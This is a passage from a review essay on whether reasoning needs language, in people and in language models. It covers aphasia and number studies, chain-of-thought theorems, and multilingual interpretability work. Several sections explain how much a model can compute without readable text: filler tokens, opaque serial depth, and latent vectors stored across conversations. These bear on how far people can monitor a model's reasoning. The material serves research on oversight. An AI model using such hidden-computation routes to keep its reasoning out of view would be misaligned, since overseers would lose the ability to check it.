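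In *Thinking through talking to yourself* (2023), Munroe extends this to conscious reasoning, arguing that a silent sentence held in working memory can itself be a judgement or a supposition, and a series of them a piece of reasoning. Munroe also holds that people draw on facts about the words they have used. Someone who remembers telling themselves "so it can't be Tuesday" can rely on that result without working it out again. Of these claims, the one about numbers is the most open to doubt, because S.A.'s arithmetic suggests that digits are enough. Fedorenko and colleagues make the same point by noting that "nine" and "9" are both symbols, but only "nine" is an English word.

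### Joining what separate systems know

Carruthers also gives language a limited but essential role. On this account, the mind contains specialised systems, or modules, for such things as geometry, the movement of objects and other people's minds. Each produces its own thoughts without language, and people use the grammar of natural language to combine them into a single thought. The sentence "The toy is to the left of the blue wall" joins a fact about geometry to one about colour. Carruthers holds that the combined thought does not exist before the sentence is formed. The combining may be unconscious, using soundless structures like Chomsky's. Carruthers offers this as a fact about how human minds happen to work and accepts that other minds might combine information differently.

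The best evidence that language serves thought began with Cheng (1986), who let rats find food in a corner of a rectangular box, then took them out, disoriented them and put them back. The corner with the food might have a long wall on its left and a short one on its right, but so would the corner diagonally opposite. The rats searched both corners equally often, even when colours or smells distinguished them. Hermer and Spelke found that young children did the same in a rectangular room with one coloured wall. Older children and adults went straight to the correct corner, and the best predictor of a child's success was whether the child spontaneously used phrases such as "left of the red one".

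Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues (1999) then gave the task to adults. Some repeated speech they heard through headphones, to keep them from using language for the task, and others reproduced a rhythm with their hands. Repeating speech badly disrupted their ability to combine the geometry with the colour, while the rhythm had relatively little effect. The adults could still remember colours and patterns while repeating speech, so the difficulty was in combining the two kinds of information.

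Later results made this harder to interpret. Chickens and monkeys can find the right corner, and more young children succeed in a larger room. Carruthers replies that the animals may use the clues one at a time, going to the coloured wall first and choosing a corner from there, and that a larger room gives children more time and reason to think. Both replies are possible, but if a monkey can find the corner without combining the clues, so could a person, which would make success in the task poor evidence of a combined thought. Fedorenko and colleagues also count navigation among the abilities that can survive severe aphasia, citing a 2010 study of reorientation by Bek and colleagues.

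### Keeping the inner voice busy

Psychologists call the headphone method verbal interference. If people silently use words to do a task, a second task that uses language should make them worse at the first, while an equally demanding non-verbal task should not. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* illustrates the logic with colour. Russian has separate basic words for light blue, *goluboy*, and dark blue, *siniy*. Winawer and colleagues (2007) found that Russian speakers had an advantage in telling apart two blues from different sides of this boundary. The advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not when the second task was non-verbal. It therefore seems to have come from using the words during the task, rather than from a permanent change in how years of speaking Russian had made them see blue.

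The psychologist Gary Lupyan has argued that words also help people sort objects, because a label draws attention to the feature that matters. In a 2009 study, Lupyan found that verbal interference made some kinds of sorting harder but not others. Fedorenko and colleagues are sceptical. They cite a 2023 imaging study by Benn and colleagues, which found that the language network does not take part when people categorize objects, and they note that some effects of interference may be unrelated to that network.

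A real weakness of the method is that repeating syllables may simply use up attention. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* points out that talking on a mobile phone can impair driving as much as drinking does, yet nobody infers from this that people use language to steer. Experimenters try to rule this out with a non-verbal task of similar difficulty, but such different tasks are hard to match. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a review of the most common type of verbal task, in which people keep repeating a sound or word, found that researchers use a wide variety of versions.

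Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023) reviewed 101 studies that used verbal interference and a control task. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things that are easy to name, remind themselves what they are supposed to be doing, and keep their place in mental arithmetic. Nearly all of these uses involve memory or attention. They found less evidence that inner speech helps with understanding other minds or with combining different kinds of information, which is the role Carruthers gave it.

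### Matching without number words

Gordon (2004) reported that the Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, had words only for roughly one, roughly two and many. In his tests, they made mistakes even when they had to lay out a row of objects to match another row in front of them. This raised the possibility that people without number words have no idea of exact quantity.

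In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) first tested how Pirahã speakers use words for quantities. When they set out spools of thread one by one, up to ten, everyone used *hói* for a single spool. When they started with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", so Pirahã would have no word even for "one". The researchers then asked 14 adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools.

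| How the researchers showed the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even row | 54 of 56 |
| In a row of uneven groups | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row that they then hid | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã did almost perfectly when they could put a balloon next to each spool. Frank and colleagues infer that they knew one extra balloon would be wrong, and so understood the idea of an exact match. The Pirahã made mistakes when they had to reproduce the quantity in a different place or after a delay, and their mistakes grew with the number of spools, as they do when people estimate. Gordon had used batteries on an uneven surface, and Frank and colleagues suspect that the batteries rolled around. Frank and colleagues call number words a "cognitive technology", an invention for keeping track of exact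 quantities.

If that is right, people who know number words but are prevented from using them should make the same mistakes. The subtitle of Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson's *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (2008) gives the result: "English-Speakers Match Like Pirahã When You Don't Let Them Count".

According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene doubted the Pirahã result, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* reviews three studies of the Pirahã and gives language a larger role, in recognising exactly any quantity above three. Even successful matching doesn't show that someone thought about the exact number, because, as Frank and colleagues point out, a person can match seven spools by repeating "one balloon, one spool" without ever thinking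 about seven. Their study is therefore compatible with Munroe's view that thoughts about large exact numbers need a code.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports on Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne, but relied on spatial strategies, while the Melbourne children relied on language. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, people could match quantities exactly only up to about the highest number they could count to. Reports that a language lacks number words also need checking. Earlier accounts said that Awetý, spoken in Brazil, had five or ten number words, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) documents twenty.

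Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) found a subtler effect in people with plenty of number words. They taught new arithmetic to students who spoke both Russian and English. The students recalled exact answers better in the language they had learned them in, but recalled approximate answers equally easily in both. Carruthers takes this as a sign that people think about exact numbers in a particular language. But the students may equally have stored the answers as phrases, as children do when they learn times tables by chanting them.

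### Growing up without language

Adults who lose language, or are briefly unable to use it, have already benefited from it for years. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argues that much of this benefit comes early. She holds that human intelligence owes a lot to analogy, the ability to see that two situations have the same structure, and that words for relations make people better at it. In one type of experiment described by Fedorenko and colleagues, an adult calls the bigger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". Children who hear these labels can solve puzzles about relative size that they would otherwise fail. Teaching a symbol for "same" has helped both children and non-human primates.

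Some deaf children go years with almost no language because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that this harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning. But they report that people who have been through it can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes. It is hard to see how they could do so if thinking happened in natural language.

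Their difficulties are compatible with either view. A child without language misses most of what other people could teach it, and would fall behind even if language served only to communicate. Carruthers makes this point even though he defends the cognitive conception. Nobody could easily acquire the concept of an electron without being told about electrons, but this doesn't show that physicists think about them in words. Gentner's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of words, because the adult's labels give the children no new information about the objects and only direct their attention to the relation between them. Even there, the child may no longer need the word after noticing the relation.

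### Format and tool

Most of this evidence is easier to interpret if one separates two roles that words might play in reasoning. Words are the format of a reasoning step if the step consists of operations on them and cannot happen without them. They are a tool if they help someone learn a concept, direct attention or store a result, while the step itself happens in another form. Carruthers makes this distinction when discussing the philosopher Andy Clark, who compares language to writing a sum on paper. On this view, a person can have each thought without a sentence, but putting it into words makes it easier to remember and build on.

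Both camps can accept this distinction, and they agree on much of what counts as using language as a tool. Fedorenko and colleagues grant that words and other symbols can make some tasks easier, and Fedorenko and Gibson co-wrote the paper that called number words a technology. Carruthers regards the use of language to learn concepts and extend memory as largely uncontroversial. The camps still disagree about whether words are ever the format of thought. Carruthers says they are when people combine the results of different modules, and Munroe says they are for exact numbers and some conscious reasoning.

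Exact numbers are the hardest case to classify. A person who holds "seven" in mind while walking to the next room is using the word to store the number, but they may have no other way to represent it. S.A. could still use digits, so his case doesn't show that he could have handled exact numbers without any symbols.

A tool can also be indispensable in practice. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without writing anything down, even though they work out each small product in their heads and use the paper only to store the results. Their need for paper doesn't mean that the multiplying happens on the page.

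## How much a model can compute without writing anything down

A standard transformer has to pass long reasoning through written tokens because it has a fixed number of layers. One forward pass does a huge amount of arithmetic, but nearly all of it happens in parallel. A 60-layer model can do at most 60 layers of sequential work before it produces the next token, however hard the question is. Each token it writes allows another 60, so writing 1,000 tokens allows a series of dependent steps up to 1,000 times as long.

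The limit on what a model can compute without writing anything down matters more if many problems have to be solved one step after another. Theorists have studied such problems using a puzzle about rearranging five objects.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Each instruction lists the cups' current positions in their new order, so "2 3 1 4 5" moves the second cup to first place, the third to second and the first to third. The task is to give the final order after many instructions. A model that writes things down can record the order after each instruction.

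| Instruction | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | C B D E A |
| 1 5 3 4 2 | C A D E B |

The model can work out each line from just the line above it and one instruction, so 128 instructions take 128 easy steps.

A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this in one pass. It can reduce the number of steps by merging neighbouring pairs of instructions at the same time, each pair into a single rearrangement. The first round turns 128 instructions into 64, the second leaves 32, and the seventh leaves one. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and a trained model has a fixed number of layers.

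Some problems have a better shortcut. If the task were to add 128 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7, a network could count how often each number occurs, because the order wouldn't matter. Nobody has found such a shortcut for five cups, and most theorists believe there isn't one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the running result did far better. To test whether this was because the written steps gave the models more to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the running result at every position without reading it back in. These did much worse than the models that could read their own steps.

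### With and without a chain of thought

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. They measure this number relative to the input length, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
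| About log *n* (10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | With all such powers allowed, exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so tracking their order takes 120 states. Theorists usually consider a problem one that computers can handle if it can be solved in polynomial time, though Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would often be impractical.

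Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers at once can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth, provided its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It is widely believed but unproven that such circuits can't solve the cups for lists of every length. The results in the last two rows apply to a slightly idealised transformer, which splits its attention evenly among the tokens it selects and rescales its vectors more flexibly. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

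Li and colleagues make the model more realistic by giving every number a fixed count of bits and rounding after each addition, as real hardware does. With these limits, a single pass can't determine whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. With *T* written tokens, however, a transformer can compute whatever a circuit of *T* logic gates can. In their proof, each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier values, the rest of the layer combines them, and the model writes the result. The vectors that mark each position store the circuit's wiring, so the proof allows a different model for every input length.

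The chain of thought in this proof is a string of 0s and 1s. Someone with the wiring diagram could check it, but it isn't in a natural language. Like Korbak and colleagues' working-memory argument, the theorems support the claim that models need tokens, but not that the tokens must be words.

### Taking the chain away

Those theorems concern what some transformer could do with the right weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) studies what any given transformer can still do without its chain of thought. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is such a circuit, and the paper derives three theorems from this.

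Replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question, keeps accuracy at or below the ceiling. If a model scores well above the ceiling, no fixed-depth computation can closely imitate its chains, so the steps in those chains must build on one another. Once the chain is finished, the model must be able to compute the answer in one pass, because it has only one left. None of the theorems depends on how the model was trained, and none requires the chain to be faithful or readable.

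To test this, He and colleagues trained small transformers on 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, a set for which the ceiling on long lists is no better than guessing, or one in 60 (1.7%). Models that wrote out a chain of running results got every list right, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, the same models scored between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer still needed the chain. On lists of 32, they scored 71% to 80% with it and no more than 1.9% without it.

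Other models had to answer without a chain from the start. These could keep track of roughly the first 8 rearrangements with 2 layers, 30 with 4 and 110 with 8. More layers therefore let a model track more rearrangements in one pass, but each model still fails beyond some length.

He and colleagues also trained models to write down only some of the running results, and these models never did better than chance. This does not follow from the theorems, since a 4-layer network can track about 30 rearrangements in one pass and so should have the capacity to leave a few results unwritten. Most likely, a solution exists but training failed to find it.

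The results for larger models are also harder to interpret. The researchers gave the open Qwen3 models the same problem in words, as rotations of an object. With a chain of thought, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62% on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3%. But the models did just as badly without a chain on two control tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, so their failure doesn't show that the problem was too deep for them. They may never have learned to do this kind of exercise in one pass.

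On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Nobody knows how many of these problems a model could at best solve without a chain, so the drop can't confirm the theorems, but it does show that the models rely heavily on what they write. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, whereas shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. A model can still find the sentence that states the answer among shuffled sentences, so this result shows how the model reads a finished chain but doesn't show whether order mattered while it was writing.

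### Dots in place of reasoning

Extra tokens can help even when they contain no intermediate results. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on two artificial problems. In one, called 3SUM, the model must determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The models could solve these problems when a row of dots replaced the written reasoning, but not when they had to answer at once. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required specially designed training data.

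The dots work because a network can check each group of three numbers in 3SUM without knowing the result for any other group. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 such groups. Each dot adds a position where some of this checking can happen, and the last position can gather the results. He and colleagues explain that the content of filler tokens is fixed in advance, so all of this takes place within one forward pass over a longer text. Filler makes the computation wider but not deeper, which is why it didn't help with long lists of rearrangements.

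The dots contain no information about the numbers in the list, but the models can't get the answer without them. So a chain of thought can help a model without revealing anything about how the model reached its answer.

Early large models didn't benefit from filler. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write dots instead of reasoning, and it did no better than when it answered directly, according to Li and colleagues. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that filler does help GPT-6 Astra on competition maths. The model scored 77% without any reasoning tokens, and adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised this by about 12 points, even though they gave it no information. Filler made little difference on most other tasks, and on one it lowered the score by up to 14 points.

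### Opaque serial depth

In the theorems, a model with 60 layers and one with 600 belong to the same class, since both numbers are fixed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes the two, called opaque serial depth. It is the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text.

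To calculate it, they break the network down into a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers, then count the steps along the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so they define its depth by the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here *C* is any circuit that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through it. Taking the minimum keeps an inefficient implementation from counting as deep reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of precomputed answers would qualify. For a language model, they mark every written token as readable and measure only the computation between tokens.

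Adding many numbers takes several steps, because each operation accepts only two. A circuit can add four numbers in two steps, by adding two pairs side by side and then adding the results. In general, *n* numbers take log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. Nobody has a practical way to find the circuit with the fewest steps for a real network, so the published step counts are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

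Redwood Research uses almost the same definition but sets a stricter rule for which tokens count as readable, based on whether their meanings come from pretraining. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the figure, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. That is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether people can follow the text. In return, a developer can calculate the figure from a proposed design before training starts. For a standard transformer it is roughly

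$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{context length} \rceil + 17\right)$$

The width is how many numbers each vector contains, the context length is how many tokens the model can take in at once, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context length of 131,072 (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total of 5,160. The table shows the effect of changing one thing about this model.

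| Change | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Twice the context length | 5,220 |
| Twice the width | 5,400 |
| Twice the layers | 10,320 |
| The same 60 layers run four times before each token | 20,640 |
| 1,000 steps in a row passed on as vectors, without text | 5,160,000 |

Making a model wider or giving it a longer context barely changes its opaque serial depth. Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in natural language has exceeded 17,000, and that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. Running its layers four times would take this mid-sized example past that record. Looping doesn't have to increase depth, because two runs through 60 layers are as deep as one run through 120. A thousand steps without text would take the example to about 300 times the record. If each of those steps ended in an ordinary token, the model would do the same amount of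 sequential computation, but its opaque serial depth would still be 5,160.

The worst case in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis is a model that stores unreadable vectors in a memory and reads them in later conversations. Each conversation can build on the vectors saved in earlier ones, so the design alone doesn't limit how many sequential steps the model can compute without writing readable text.

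Depth measures how long a hidden computation could be, not how much useful reasoning it contains. Redwood Research itself attributes the high figure for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in the definition, because the figure comes from a long series of operations that each take very little compute.

### What current models solve in one pass

A more direct approach is to stop a model from writing any reasoning and see which problems it can still solve. Researchers often report the result as a time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on maths problems, with the horizon doubling about every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical entrant in the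 AIME, an American school competition, would take.

GPT-6 Astra is far above that trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That nearly ninefold increase would have taken more than two years at Greenblatt's rate. The institute warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

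Subramani tried to rule this out by writing new questions that chain several facts together. To answer one of them, a model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name (Tesla), count the letters in his surname (five) and name the chemical element with that atomic number (boron). Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade indirectly.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra correct | Sol correct |
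|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Both models gave one-word answers, and OpenAI's system showed no reasoning tokens. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, and a model might sometimes guess the answer without working through every link. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because Subramani had just invented many of the questions.

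The LessWrong analysis *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* also found a large improvement, but its estimate of the horizon is uncertain. It compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of tasks. Without a chain of thought, accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths, from 34% to 78% on chess puzzles and from 59% to 99% on stories about false beliefs. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, which left too few hard problems to find the limit of its ability. The analysts therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This gave a horizon of about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour problems, and that the data support only a figure above about 8 minutes. The objection is fair, because the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary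 problems and was 2.5 hours without them.

How much thinking Astra can do in one pass depends on the task, so its 30-minute horizon in maths doesn't apply to everything. People working on a competition problem often try one approach after another, while a network can explore several at once. Subramani's questions allow less of this parallel work because each fact is needed to look up the next. Subramani guesses that someone who knew the facts could answer them in under two minutes, yet Astra often gets the longest ones wrong. It also solved only 15% of KenKen number puzzles and 31% of sudokus without writing. Astra also still needs to write to solve some problems. For one test, OpenAI selected maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve.

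Greater depth does not seem to explain the jump by itself. Redwood Research quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, Astra included, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Subramani suspects that the looped design helps because running the layers again gives the model another chance to look up a fact. In an ordinary transformer, the early layers may hold a fact that turns out to be needed only later in the pass, after those layers have run. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence, but that doesn't explain what inside the model lets it take more steps without writing.

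## Whether the human evidence carries over to language models

One could argue from the evidence on aphasia that, because people can reason without language, reasoning must take place in some other form, and words only help to record or report it. By this argument, an AI doesn't have to reason in words either.

The claim that people can reason without language is well supported for adults, at least when they find rules, complete patterns or do sums. It is less clear that words only record or report reasoning, because exact numbers and some conscious reasoning may depend on them. Extending the claim to language models is the biggest step, because they are a different kind of system and may need language even where people don't.

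### Which language the middle layers use

A model's activations are vectors rather than words, but this alone doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning in a natural language. The vectors might encode English words, and the model would then be reasoning in English in another notation, just as an English telegram is still in English when it is sent in Morse code.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for signs of this in Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", and stopped where the Chinese word for "flower" should come. After each layer, the researchers converted the vector at the last position into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the final layer. In the largest model, which has 80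 layers, the first 40 produced no clear prediction. In roughly the next 30, the English version of the right word was more likely than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the more likely of the two only in the last ten.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work with concepts, rather than translating into English and back as these results might suggest. They think the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model has seen so much English. In the middle layers, the vectors were only about a fifth as close to the vectors for words in the vocabulary as those are to one another, which means that much of what they contained had no bearing on the next word. The researchers also note that they tested single words, and that their method can't detect anything in a vector that doesn't affect the next token.

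Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, give English a larger role. They used the same method on whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and again found that words with substantial meaning first appeared in a form close to English. They also steered the model by adding vectors to its activations to push the output in some direction. This worked better with vectors computed from English text, even when the model was reading and writing another language.

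If models needed English as an internal medium, a model trained without it should work differently. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures containing 20% to 90% English, and one on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke the activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the different languages. In the 12-layer models, features near the input and output tended to respond to one language, while those in the middle responded to several. The model without English showed the same pattern. The 4-layer models did not, so the pattern may appear only in deeper models.

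A feature that responds to several languages might still play no part in the answer. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change the activations and observe what the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. They then made three kinds of change:

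- When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the prompt used.
- When they replaced the features for opposites with those for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language, although this took about six times the normal activation.
- When they replaced the features that track the language of the prompt, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

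The features for largeness often affected the English words "large" and "big" more directly than their equivalents in other languages, so Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual system.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tests for shared concepts by moving activations between prompts in different languages. In *When Meanings Meet* (2026), Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied this method to 26 training snapshots of one model, EuroLLM. In their example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers insert activations for "mill", averaged over prompts that translate it from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If the model now writes "moulin", French for "mill", the concept must have carried over between languages. Across 256 pairs of concepts, the model mostly produced the right word for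 an inserted concept at least as often as when it translated the same word normally, and this began early in training. Körner and colleagues also checked answers by hand and found that some apparent gains came from a change in behaviour rather than better translation. For instance, the unaltered model tended to copy the French word "coin" ("corner") because English has a word with the same spelling.

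### Concepts, languages and reasoning steps

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) challenge the idea that the middle layers are neutral between languages. They took 400,000 sentences that each existed in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged a model's vectors over each sentence, and compared the result with the average for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

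Harrasse and colleagues had found shared features in Llama 3.2 1B, the same model that Martins and Dunn used. The two results are compatible because a vector can contain both a sentence's meaning and its language. A model also has to keep track of the language to answer in it. The activations therefore contain information about the language, but the experiments that alter them show that either the concept or the language can change while the other stays the same.

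The sharing also seems to extend beyond language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another, whether they are sentences, sums, images or sounds. It reports that researchers can use English to read and steer this shared space even when the input isn't English.

Most of these experiments test translation or word choice, which need little reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues give a better example of reasoning with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active while it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had worked out the state as an intermediate step and used it without writing it down.

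*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) examines longer maths problems in 11 languages. The experiments cut a model's written reasoning short to test whether the model can already answer. Models often had the right answer before the end of their reasoning, and their internal predictions developed similarly across languages, broadly following the pattern for English. This was clearest in languages with plenty of training data and was harder to find on difficult problems. But a model that answers early has still read part of its own written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that it could have answered without any.

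Together, the studies are good evidence that the computation between tokens isn't in English or any other single language. But the models' concepts came from training on human text, and a concept that isn't specific to one language may still depend heavily on what languages have in common.

### Grammar and reasoning as separate skills

The human evidence also suggests that reasoning is a different ability from handling language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) applies this to AI by distinguishing two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with "the keys on the cabinet". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people.

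Mahowald and colleagues found the models of the time surprisingly good at formal competence and patchy at functional competence. They argued that a model would need both to use language as people do, and that this might require separate mechanisms, as in the brain. Reasoning models have since become far better at functional competence, so the gap in performance is now weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. But two skills can develop at different speeds while using the same mechanisms, or reach the same level using different ones, so researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether the mechanisms are separate.

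### Searching for a language network in a model

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested language models with the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. They gave the models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long, and selected the 1% of units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the made-up words. A unit is one number in the vector that a layer produces. Like the brain's language network, these units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

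The researchers then switched off the language units. Given "The quick brown fox", an intact model continued "jumps over the lazy dog", and so did a model with the same number of randomly chosen units switched off. With its language units off, one model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The researchers also used similar localizers to search for counterparts of two other brain networks.

| How the researchers found the units | Brain network it normally locates | Models where switching them off did the expected damage |
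|---|---|---|
| Sentences, against made-up words | Language | 10 of 10 |
| Harder arithmetic, against easier arithmetic | Multiple demand | 3 of 10 |
| Stories about false beliefs, against stories about outdated photographs | Reasoning about other minds | 4 of 10 |

All the models tested had units that mattered especially for language, but only some had identifiable units for reasoning. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say larger ones might be more specialised.

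In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, AlKhamissi compares the damaged models to people who have had a stroke. The comparison fails in the respect that matters most for the argument about AI. S.A. had lost his grammar but could still see shapes and digits, so researchers could set him puzzles without using sentences, whereas a text-only model takes in everything through language. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that a model without its language units can't understand any question in words, and that the brain's separation of language from other abilities is "not evident" in models. The resulting failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the model could still reason, just as a failed syllogism would have been weak evidence about S.A.'s reasoning. As a better test, AlKhamissi suggests using a model that also accepts images and checking whether it can still recognise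 objects or do maths after losing its language units.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits instead of single units. A circuit is a small part of a model, usually no more than 5% of it, that can do a task on its own. They found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in each of five models. If models were organised like the brain, formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but also little with one another. However, a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which is some sign of a division.

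The answer seems to depend partly on the method. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a localizer modeled on those from brain research and found common units for several kinds of grammatical agreement, whereas Hanna and colleagues had found little overlap between formal tasks. Hanna and colleagues also warn that setting a unit to zero can push a model's activations outside their normal range, so the resulting damage may not show what the unit was doing. Switching off random units, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, is only a partial check for this problem.

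*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. In all 17 models it tested, switching off the neurons most selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English, but switching off those most selective for English reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The language that stood out, and how clearly it did, also depended on how the analysts ranked the neurons.

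Even a perfect separation between a model's units for language and its units for reasoning would support only part of the argument about AI. It would show that the model's reasoning within one forward pass doesn't use the language units, but the model might still have to write down its results to reason for longer. A model with no separation might also reason well in vectors, using the same units for grammar and logic.

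### Learning to reason from text

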